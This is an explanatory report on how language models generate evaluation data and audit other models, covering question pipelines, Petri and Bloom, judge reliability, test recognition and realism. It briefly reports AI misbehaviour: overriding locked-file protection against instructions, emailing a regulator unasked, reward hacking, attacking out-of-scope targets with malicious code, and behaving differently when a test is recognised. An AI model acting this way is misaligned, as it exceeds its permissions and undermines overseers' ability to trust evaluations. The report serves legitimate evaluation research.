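False accusations also need a visible correction. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers of the ICML contest rechecked every claimed falsification. But Hugging Face froze the verdicts on the public leaderboard at the deadline, and the commenter later counted hundreds of claims still marked both verified and falsified. A reader who looks up one of those papers should be able to see which verdict a person has checked.

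## How models generate test data for other models

A replication attempt has a published result to aim for. For most other tests of language models, someone has to write the questions and work out the answers, and evaluators now often have another model do both. This synthetic evaluation data ranges from lists of exam questions to fictional companies in which an agent has to decide what to do.

### Writing one question

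Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot can help foragers avoid deadly mushrooms. The evaluators first narrow this to a specific skill they can test, such as telling a deadly species from the edible one that people confuse it with. They then choose a field guide as the source for the questions, so that the model writing them doesn't have to rely on memory.

*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) describes how to turn such a document into questions. Software divides the text into sections. A model lists the topics in each section that would make difficult questions, then writes one question per topic, along with the correct answer and an explanation of it. The explanation never appears in the test, but having to write it makes the model less likely to supply a wrong answer with the question. The model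 under test has to answer without seeing the passage, which makes its task harder than the question writer's, and the method depends on this difference.

One section of the invented field guide gives the colour of two spore prints, the marks that spores leave when a mushroom cap lies on paper. The deadly death cap leaves a white print, and the edible paddy straw mushroom leaves a pink one. The table shows the process for one question from this section.

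| Stage | Question | Reference answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | What colour is its spore print? | White | Without the passage, nobody can tell which mushroom "its" means |
| First repair | What colour is the death cap's spore print? | White | Every model gets it right, and it doesn't ask about telling species apart |
| Harder version | A forager has either a death cap or a paddy straw mushroom. How would a spore print help? | White means death cap, and a mushroom with a pink print is safe to eat | A mycologist notes that some other poisonous mushrooms also leave pink prints |
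| Final version | The same | White points to the death cap. Pink rules it out but doesn't show that the mushroom is safe | None found |

People make the first mistake too. Majurski and Matuszek found it in human-written reading test questions, such as "What day was the game played on?" That question makes sense next to a passage about Super Bowl 50 but not on its own, so they had a model rewrite it to name the game and the stadium.

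The mycologist's correction matters most because a chatbot graded against the earlier reference answer would have earned full marks for dangerous advice. The field guide's section doesn't contradict that answer, so an automatic check against the source could easily have missed the error.

### Filtering thousands of questions

Pipelines usually generate far more questions than they need and discard the bad ones. To find near-duplicates, software converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar the lists are. *CreativeBench* (2026), a set of programming problems, flags any pair with a similarity above 0.85, where identical texts would score 1. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) also tries to prevent duplicates by showing the model that writes the questions those already accepted from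 the same book chapter. If a question fails verification, the pipeline tries to repair it and checks it again, up to a fixed number of times.

A question can also have a second correct answer that its writer overlooked. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test for search agents, has several agents of different ability attempt each question. If any of them finds a different answer that meets all the conditions, the pipeline drops the question.

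Evaluators then remove questions that are too easy. *CreativeBench* drops a problem if GPT-4 solves it in all five attempts. This is a loose filter, because a problem that GPT-4 solves 90% of the time still has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of staying in. A stricter filter would remove more easy questions, but it would still tend to keep questions with wrong reference answers, which look very hard because correct responses are marked wrong.

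Keeping only the questions that models often miss can raise the share with wrong reference answers. The pipeline in *ARCH-B* (2026) generated 2,200 questions, gave them to four models, and kept the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly. If 5% of the original questions, or 110, had a wrong reference answer that no model happened to give, all 110 would pass the filter. They would make up 11% of the remaining questions and three-quarters of the 147 that every model missed. *ARCH-B* acknowledges that questions missed by every model may be ambiguous or invalid, and people reviewed all 1,013.

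The filter also puts the four screening models at a disadvantage. They average about 36% on the 1,013 questions because the pipeline selected questions they tended to get wrong. An equally capable model that took no part in the screening would probably score higher.

Human checks can reject a large share of what automatic filters accept. For *SkillGenBench* (2026), automatic checks first screened tasks for difficulty and reliability. People then inspected 678 tasks and kept 187 (27.6%), rejecting some for being too easy or unrealistic rather than wrong. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), which tests whether agents can look up facts and calculate with them, people judged 76% of the generated questions valid. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 20%. If it got none of the invalid questions right, it would have scored about 26% on the valid ones.

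### Four kinds of test material

Questions based on documents work best for testing factual knowledge, such as the contents of a company's manuals or a new area of research. Majurski and Matuszek found that such questions ranked models in nearly the same order as human-written ones, but their quality depended on which model wrote them. Phi-4 often added irrelevant content that was not in the passage, and o4-mini drew on outside knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%, possibly because the many details in the questions hinted at the answer. Most of the larger models that wrote questions scored above 9.5 out of 10 for correct answers, but Llama 4 Maverick did the scoring and was also one of the writers.

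An evaluator who already has a good item can instead make variants of it. In a calculation problem, a program can change the numbers and work out the new answer, so nobody has to trust a model's arithmetic. Variants can also show what causes a behaviour. Anthropic tested models in a scenario where an agent discovers wrongdoing at a fictional company and may report it to outsiders. Researchers then removed elements of the scenario one at a time. Models reported much less often when their instructions no longer encouraged them to act independently. Some still tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

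However, variants inherit the faults of the original, and many variants of a few items provide less evidence than the same number of independent items. Suppose an evaluator makes five versions of each of ten scenarios, and scores on any two versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The 50 versions are then equivalent to about 17 independent ones, by the formula for panels of graders.

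Deliberately damaged text can be used to test graders, just as planted errors can be used to test verifiers. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), Eigler, Libovický and Hurych had models rewrite correct texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. For the mushroom answer, the mildest version would only change the wording, while the worst might say that a pink print means death cap. A good automatic grader should give lower scores as the damage increases, and researchers can check this without rating the texts by hand.

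Eigler and colleagues ranked several automatic scoring methods by how well they tracked the damage, and then by how well they tracked human ratings. On questions about Czech and Slovak regional knowledge, the two rankings had a correlation of up to 0.96. On a second set of questions, in English, the correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.87, depending on which model did the damage and how researchers prompted it. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 for news summaries, and from 0.27 to 0.54 for four of the five translation pairs. The correlation was much higher for the fifth pair, Czech to Ukrainian, partly because one scoring method could not process Cyrillic, so it was easy to rank last.

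The results may vary so much because the damage level is only an instruction to the model. If the model makes a "level 3" text worse than its "level 4" text, the supposedly known order is wrong. A program that replaces one number with another avoids this problem but can create only simple errors. Eigler and colleagues also warn against using the same model to damage the texts and to grade them.

Simulated users are useful for testing behaviour that appears only over several turns. A user might ask whether a mushroom is edible and mention two messages later that a child has already eaten some. Unlike a fixed script, a model playing the user can react to the chatbot's replies. But it may describe the emergency more calmly and completely than a frightened parent would, which makes the test easier. *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025), part of a guide to AI evaluation,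 warns that models may also misrepresent the circumstances and values of groups that are rare in their training data.

### Using one model to probe another

Early model-written tests of behaviour were multiple-choice questionnaires. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had models write questions about tendencies such as seeking power. One set contains about 24,500 questions in 16 categories, though people wrote roughly a third of the questions. A typical one is whether the model will ever be able to check its own code without human help, and one of the two answers counts as a sign of power-seeking. Some questions had missing options or the wrong answer marked. Even without such errors, a questionnaire only measures what a model chooses when asked about itself, which may differ from what it does when it has the opportunity.

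Anthropic released Petri, a free, open-source tool for testing models, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed, and Petri uses three models to run the test. The auditor creates the situation and plays everyone in it except the target, which is the model under test. The judge then scores the conversation.

One built-in seed tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, the auditor works from a single paragraph. It invents the user, writes the target's standing instructions and starts the conversation. In other seeds, it also invents software tools and their output. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default. The judge then scores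 it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy, and must cite specific messages as reasons.

People still write and refine the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises researchers to try a draft on several models, including older ones that misbehave more readily, then read the conversations and correct the seed. Version 2.0 also added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them, so that the target is less likely to recognise the test. Together, the filter and more realistic seeds made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. Some targets missed these opportunities, which could explain a low score.

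For that release, Anthropic ran each target on 181 seeds with two auditors, and three judges scored the resulting 362 conversations per target. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds tend to elicit each behaviour.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as independent of any AI company. Petri 3.0 has an add-on that can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in actual use.

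Petri is designed to discover unexpected behaviour, while Bloom, another Anthropic tool, measures how often a known behaviour occurs. Bloom works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A model first analyses a description of the behaviour and any examples, then generates many scenarios that might elicit it. An agent acts out each scenario with the target model, and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

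Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours. One was encouraging a user's delusions, such as a belief in telepathic contact with a pet. The team developed all four tests in only a few days. Bloom writes new scenarios on each run, so in *Petri Bloom*, the guide to the current version, Meridian Labs asks researchers to publish their full settings with any result.

Auditors can also start from real conversations. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them, to test whether three models would exceed what the user had asked for, for example by overriding the protection on a locked file. When a judge had to pick the more realistic of two sessions, it chose the continued sessions over other real ones 42% of the time, compared with 43% for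 the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that Petri had built from scratch. Kimi K3 kept overriding the file protection even when the project's instructions explicitly prohibited it, while the other two models stopped.

### Checking the scores

To test Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With 40 conversations, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. It may also be lower on new material, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

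A high rank correlation does not guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. A judge that scored every conversation two points too high would rank them perfectly but count every 5 as a 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently on the low and high ones.

They also tested the whole pipeline on models with known behaviour. They instructed models to show ten quirks, such as flattery or growing steadily more enthusiastic, and hid these instructions from the judge. For nine of the ten quirks, Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. This was a fairly easy test, because the instructions used the same description of each quirk that Bloom received. A natural tendency may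 be weaker and may not match the researcher's description as well.

The choice of auditor also affects the result. When GPT-5 acted out the scenarios for the enthusiasm quirk, the quirky and ordinary models differed by only about one point, compared with about six for other auditors. A low score may therefore mean that the auditor did a poor job of drawing out the behaviour.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that even the auditor's background material can change Petri's scores. They tested for reward hacking, which here meant using improper workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. In two of four pairings of auditor and target, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the other. Giving it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the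 score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

A summary of the benchmark, without any records, produced most of the same increase, so the records themselves seem to have mattered little. Perhaps the summary worked because it gave the auditor ideas for tempting the target. Neither the records nor the summary consistently affected the other two behaviours in the study, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

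Slater and colleagues averaged the scores of three model judges, whose agreement with one another was moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures don't measure whether the judges agree with people. Anthropic recommends reading the conversations as well as the scores. A single clear case of bad behaviour is informative even if the average is unreliable.

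### Reasons for using synthetic data

People most often use models to generate test data because it is fast. The speed helps most when a person can quickly judge an item's quality, as with a short factual question, or when researchers want a rough first look at a new model. Checking specialist material takes much longer. *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* advises using real data if nobody can verify the synthetic version, and notes that models often miss the peculiarities of legal filings and medical records.

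Synthetic data can also protect privacy. A hospital could test a system that summarises patient records on invented patients, without sending anyone's real records to an outside company. This works if the model invents the patients from a general description. If it starts from real records, or memorised some in training, it may reproduce personal details. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk. Removing everything distinctive reduces it, but may also remove the unusual combinations of illnesses that make real records hard to summarise.

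Rare situations are a stronger case for synthetic data. If one in 1,000 questions from foragers is about a deadly species, a random sample of 3,000 real questions would contain about three. A model can write 3,000 such questions in a day. If the chatbot answered all of them safely, its error rate on questions like these would probably be below 0.1%. But foragers may describe mushrooms less accurately than the model does, and the model can only write about emergencies that it or its users think of. Generated questions also can't show how often the situation arises. A 2% error rate on questions about deadly species means 20 bad answers per million questions if one question in 1,000 is about a deadly species, but only 0.2 if one in 100,000 is.

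Finally, evaluators can generate new questions that no model has seen in training. This prevents a model from reciting memorised answers, but it may still know the underlying facts. For example, a new question about the date of Super Bowl 50 tests something that most models have read many times. Majurski and Matuszek tried their method on two academic papers, one of them a 2021 review of robotic hands that newer models could well have seen. To test whether a model can work with unfamiliar information, evaluators need source material from after its training ended, or facts invented for the test.

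Once someone publishes new questions, they can also end up in training data. Evaluators can generate replacements, but the new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so a change in score could come from the test instead of the model. Running an older model on both sets would help to separate these two causes. Gupta and colleagues add that if Bloom's scenarios enter future training data, models may learn to recognise the test's style even when every scenario is new.

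## What synthetic tests measure and what they miss

Evaluators who rely on a generated test need to know whether its reference answers are correct, whether its questions are hard enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, whether it ranks systems as a human-written test would, and whether it resembles real use. A test whose answers are all correct can still fail on the other three criteria.

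Suppose the company with the mushroom chatbot generates 200 questions from a field guide, and a mycologist confirms every reference answer. The company also pays mycologists to write 200 questions of their own, then gives both tests to four chatbots.

| Chatbot | Human-written test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 94% |
| B | 74% | 97% |
| C | 65% | 98% |
| D | 51% | 90% |

The generated test is too easy, since even the weakest chatbot scores 90%. It also ranks C first instead of A. Both tests may also be unlike real use. Their questions describe the gills, smell and spore print, whereas a forager writes "brown one under an oak, can we fry it?" A chatbot that never asks for missing details could score highest on either test and still give dangerous advice.

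### Correct answers

Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests counting, comparing and other reasoning about quantities in a passage. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the final CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid, meaning they followed the rules given to the original human writers.

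The human-written questions were not clearly better than the generated ones. Sixteen language researchers compared the two and judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. These differences mean little with only about 30 questions of each kind per test, but the results give no reason to assume that a human-written test is flawless.

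Newer models write more consistent tests. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), five models wrote customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Each task paired a customer's request with a description of what the agent should do. Three model judges, two of which had also written some of the tasks, scored how well that description fitted the request and the company's policy. Tasks by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always scored higher than tasks by the three Llama models, whichever model judged them. In the low-scoring airline tasks, the expected behaviour often skipped a required confirmation, mishandled compensation or included a forbidden action, so an agent that followed the policy would lose marks.

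However, these scores partly measure detail. Koren and colleagues also scored the airline tasks in τ³-bench, a hand-built benchmark, and those tasks scored about as low as the ones generated by the two smallest Llama models. τ³-bench typically records only the final outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation, while the generated tasks spell out each step. A short answer key can therefore be correct and still get a low score.

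*CHIMERA* (2026) has a similar weakness. Two model judges compared problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard human-written test. On average, they ranked the generated problems higher for clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning. But the judges came from the same two companies as the models that wrote the problems, and a problem ranked highly for depth may still be easy to solve.

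### Difficulty

Gill and colleagues measured difficulty directly by giving five models both versions of each reading test. The CondaQA figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures measure how closely an answer's words match the reference answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
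| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the generated versions, by 0.4 to 14.3 points on CondaQA and 16.6 to 24.1 points on DROP.

CondaQA also has a stricter measure, which counts a set as right only if a model answers the same question correctly for all four versions of a passage. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the guitar burns too, which changes the answer to whether he could still play it. Llama 3.3 got 36.4% of the generated sets right, against 51.2% of the human-written ones. These percentages match 16 sets out of 44 and 22 out of 43, so the difference could be due to chance.

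Part of the overall gap may come from filtering. Gill and colleagues kept a generated question only if a researcher found it valid and at least two of three people gave the same answer. They did not filter the original human-written tests this way, so those tests may be harder partly because they contain more ambiguous questions.

Question length does not explain the gap. In CondaQA, the human-written questions were longer and harder. But when Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from documents, the generated questions were usually longer than the human-written ones, and models did unexpectedly well on the longest. Extra words can add a step of reasoning, but they can also reveal the answer.

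Most of these models date from 2024. Synthetic tests are also not always easier. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicting information in company documents, using 27 natural conflicts and 282 synthetic ones. The models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the synthetic ones, which was not a significant difference. But their answers were much more faithful to the documents in the natural cases, scoring 0.827 against 0.684 in the synthetic ones. With only 27 natural cases, a few unusual ones could shift either comparison.

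### Ranking

An easy test can still be useful if it puts systems in the right order. Researchers often measure this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Four chatbots form six pairs. In the mushroom example, both tests put A, B and C above D, so they agree on three pairs. They order A, B and C in reverse, so they disagree on the other three. Tau is therefore (3 − 3) / 6 = 0. If the generated test had swapped only B and C, tau would be (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

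With so few systems, a high tau can easily be luck. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings give a tau of at least 0.67, so a random ranking would score that high 17% of the time.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studies systems that search a set of documents and have a language model write an answer from what they find. For each of four document collections, it compares a test of about 100 human questions with a test of 100 written by GPT-4o. The first experiment varied the search settings, such as whether the system retrieved one, five or ten passages. The two tests mostly agreed, with an average tau of 0.84 when answers were scored by overlap with the reference wording.

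They then kept the search fixed and compared five models that wrote the answers. Agreement was much worse, and tau was negative for some collections and scoring methods. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that differences in style matter more when different models write the answers. They also note that the test may have favoured GPT-4o, which wrote the questions and was one of the five models. Another likely reason is that retrieving more passages usually helped, so almost any sensible test would detect the improvement, but which of two similar models is better may depend on the kind of question.

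The results from Gill and colleagues also vary. The table above gives a tau of 1 between the human-written and generated versions of DROP, but −0.2 for CondaQA, where GPT-4o moves from last place to first. Several models were only a few points apart on CondaQA, so chance may explain some of the change in ranking.

The most favourable evidence comes from Majurski and Matuszek. On multiple-choice questions, the model rankings from the human and generated tests had a Spearman correlation (an alternative to tau) of 0.97. The scores agreed less well, with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.75, so the generated test was better at ranking models than at measuring how well each one did.

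Several features of this study made agreement easier. The ranking averaged results from six datasets, which evens out the oddities of each one, and the models differed widely in size. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, had also rewritten most of the human questions and supplied wrong options for them. The questions Maverick generated agreed best with the human test, perhaps partly because it had helped write both. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the questions, the correlation between rankings fell to 0.56.

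Together, these studies support using a generated test to compare search settings or to compare models that differ greatly in ability. They give much less reason to trust it for choosing between two models of similar ability.

### Resemblance to real use

People looking for information ask different questions than a model does when it has just read the answer. Van Elburg and colleagues took some of their human questions from employees' conversations with two chatbots at Pega, a software company. These were often general or vague, such as "What is a query in data connection?" The generated questions were more specific. For one collection of Wikipedia pages, a typical human question was how many state parks Virginia has, and the answer depends on the year. GPT-4o asked which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular festival in 2009.

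The top-ranked passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, so the generated tests were less able to detect the disadvantage of retrieving only one passage. Human questions often needed several passages, and systems that retrieved only one did consistently worse on most of the human tests. On the measure that tracks this, average tau between the two kinds of test was only 0.08.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 real search queries with 31 generated ones. The real queries were shorter, and more of them asked "what" something was.

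Human-written questions aren't always realistic either. Crowd workers wrote the questions in SQuAD, one of van Elburg and colleagues' four datasets, to build a test, not because they needed the answers. The expected answers are short phrases from the text, and looking up such phrases is an unusual way to use a chatbot.

### Self-preference and circularity

A model that grades answers may favour those that resemble its own, a bias known as self-preference. Rahmani and colleagues studied this using entries to a 2023 search competition. GPT-4 and human experts had both rated the relevance of each retrieved passage from 0 to 3, and GPT-4's ratings were about 0.28 points higher on average.

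The researchers then estimated how GPT-4's judgements affected NDCG and MAP, two standard measures of search quality that run from 0 to 1. GPT-4's leniency raised scores by about 0.21 on NDCG and 0.07 on MAP. Systems built on GPT models gained a further 0.03 on MAP, but their extra gain on NDCG was too small to distinguish from zero.

Self-preference was therefore much smaller than general leniency, but it can distort a ranking more, because adding 0.03 to only some systems' scores can move one past a close rival. Adding 0.07 to every system's score leaves the order unchanged. The study covers a single competition, and only 18 of the queries came from GPT-4.

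A model may also have an advantage on questions it wrote itself, but the reading tests show no sign of this. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, yet on CondaQA it gained only 3.0 points from the switch to the generated version, compared with 14.3 for GPT-4o. On DROP, its gain was in the middle of the five. However, people supplied the reference answers in this study, so GPT-4 Turbo could not earn marks for its own mistakes.

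Without such a check, a test can be circular. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about 100 of 1,000 facts about mushrooms, and the model that writes the test makes 80 of the same errors. If that model writes the reference answers from memory, the chatbot loses marks on only the other 20 and scores 98%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

Filtering out easy questions can make this worse. If all the models make the same mistake as the reference answer, they all appear to be right, and the pipeline discards the question as easy, though it could have led a person to discover the mistake.

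Using a source document prevents many of these mistakes, but the model still selects the questions. If it fails to predict that people might try to make a death cap safe by boiling it, it may never generate a question about that, even if the field guide gives the answer.

### Recognising a test

Even a well-written test can give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers had noticed this evaluation awareness by 2024, when Claude 3 Opus wrote during a task that an out-of-place sentence might be a joke or a check on its attention.

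Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting these remarks gives a lower bound on how often it recognises tests. Asking the model directly gives something closer to an upper bound, because the question itself raises the possibility.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the user had a genuine need for the answer. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

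The main result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose three test transcripts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall. Models also easily recognised the benchmarks' human-written exam questions, so the problem is not limited to synthetic tests.

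Style affects these judgements. When Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts from real coding sessions, all six found Claude Opus 4.5's the most realistic. They showed almost no tendency to favour their own family's transcripts. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

Generated scenarios can be recognizable as tests because they are too dramatic. An agent may find clear proof of a crime, be bluntly told to ignore it and have nobody else to contact, a combination that is rare in real offices. Simulated tools can also return inconsistent results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, reports that the model sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in a simulation.

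OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some of the highest published rates of a model openly stating that it is being evaluated. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested the model for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

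Awareness can make a model look safer than it is, but also more dangerous. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, the institute found that Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. But in real incidents, models from other companies have wrongly concluded that parts of their surroundings were simulated, so a model's belief that its target is fake offers little protection.

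There is also evidence that models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with being tested, and the models behaved differently on safety tests.

### Making tests more realistic

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried to make audits by Petri, the automated testing tool, harder to recognise. Before each message, the auditor writes four drafts. In two rounds, a copy of the target model suggests how to make each draft more realistic, and the auditor revises it. The copy then chooses the version that looks most like real use.

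To measure realism, another copy of the target reads a whole audit and a real conversation and picks the more realistic one. If the copy could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time.

| Target model | Ordinary audit picked | Revised audit picked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

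The revised audits were more realistic for all four models, but their realism rates were still far from 50%. In coding tests, running the target inside the software it would normally use, such as Claude Code, also raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

The target model chose the drafts and judged the results, so the audits may have been partly fitted to its own criteria for realism. That is less of a problem than usual, because the target is the model to which the audit has to seem realistic. Transcript scores from two other models also indicate that the audited models expressed suspicion less often.

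Making a test more realistic can move it away from the behaviour it was meant to measure. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that this happened to revised audits, especially with GPT-5.5. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's suggestions took the test's specific goal into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's.

The revised audits also produced different misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused blunt harmful requests but often complied when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the revised audits, where it raised its concerns inside the company, than in ordinary ones, where it sometimes emailed a regulator without being asked. These changes show that an ordinary audit can miss one problem and exaggerate another. They do not prove that the models had been changing their behaviour because they thought they were being tested, since the revised scenarios were also subtler and longer.

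OpenAI instead started from 54,218 real coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-6 Astra write that turn using simulated tools. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real version from each pair, it chose Astra's 42.6% of the time. This is much closer to 50% than the Petri audits came, but the test was easier to pass because both versions shared a real beginning.

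Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was 57% when tasks in which either model voiced awareness were left out, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

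### Better authors, real material and human controls

Having a different company's model write the test removes the most direct form of favouritism, but it does not make that model's mistakes independent of those made by the models being tested. Kohli found that models from different companies often make the same errors. The capability of the model that writes the test can matter more than its family. Rankings based on GPT-4.1's questions matched those based on human questions much more closely than rankings based on GPT-4.1 mini's questions did, although both models come from OpenAI. Using several models to write the questions does not necessarily help either, since Majurski and Matuszek found that a group of five did no better than Llama 4 Maverick alone. They recommend first trying out question-writing models on subjects for which human questions already exist.

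Real user material does more than anything else to make a test resemble actual use. The audits that Lim and Neo built by continuing real coding sessions looked almost as realistic as the sessions themselves. But a new product has no past users, and emergencies may be too rare to appear in a sample. Users may also object to having their conversations reused. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of the public, so its simulation is more informative about use inside the company than outside it.

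Human-written control questions are the most direct check on a generated test. The evaluator mixes them in with the generated questions and compares the scores. The evaluator needs only a few to find out whether the generated questions are too easy. If a chatbot gets 94% of the generated questions right but only 70% of 50 control questions, the 24-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, because the standard error of the control score is about six points.

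Checking a ranking takes many more human-written control questions. Suppose one chatbot leads another by three percentage points, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. The evaluator would need nearly 900 control questions for that lead to be twice its standard error. An evaluator who had that many would have little reason to generate a synthetic test for the comparison.

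## Whether automated tests can show that a system is fit for use

Suppose the mushroom chatbot gives a safe, correct answer to all 1,000 questions in a generated test, and the company concludes that it is fit to advise foragers. The conclusion follows only if six premises are true:

1. The test measures what foragers need from the chatbot.
2. The conditions of the test match real use.
3. The grading is right.
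4. The chatbot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
5. The test is large and varied enough to reveal rare failures.
6. The failures that remain are acceptable for this use.

A perfect score does not establish any of the six premises. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 53% (0.9⁶). If any premise is false, the test has not shown that the chatbot is fit for use, although it may still be fit.

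### Passing a test and doing the job

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, gives an AI agent a reported problem in real open-source software. The agent changes the code and succeeds if the result passes a set of automated tests. The people who maintain the software also want code that other programmers can read, that follows the project's conventions and that breaks nothing else.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much this matters. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models to decide whether they would accept them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by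 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this correction, acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points lower than pass rates on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed. Some objections were about style, but in other cases the code did not solve the reported problem or broke something else.

The automated tests also did not reveal a difference in code quality between models. GPT-5 passed them on 61 of 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality than code from Anthropic's models.

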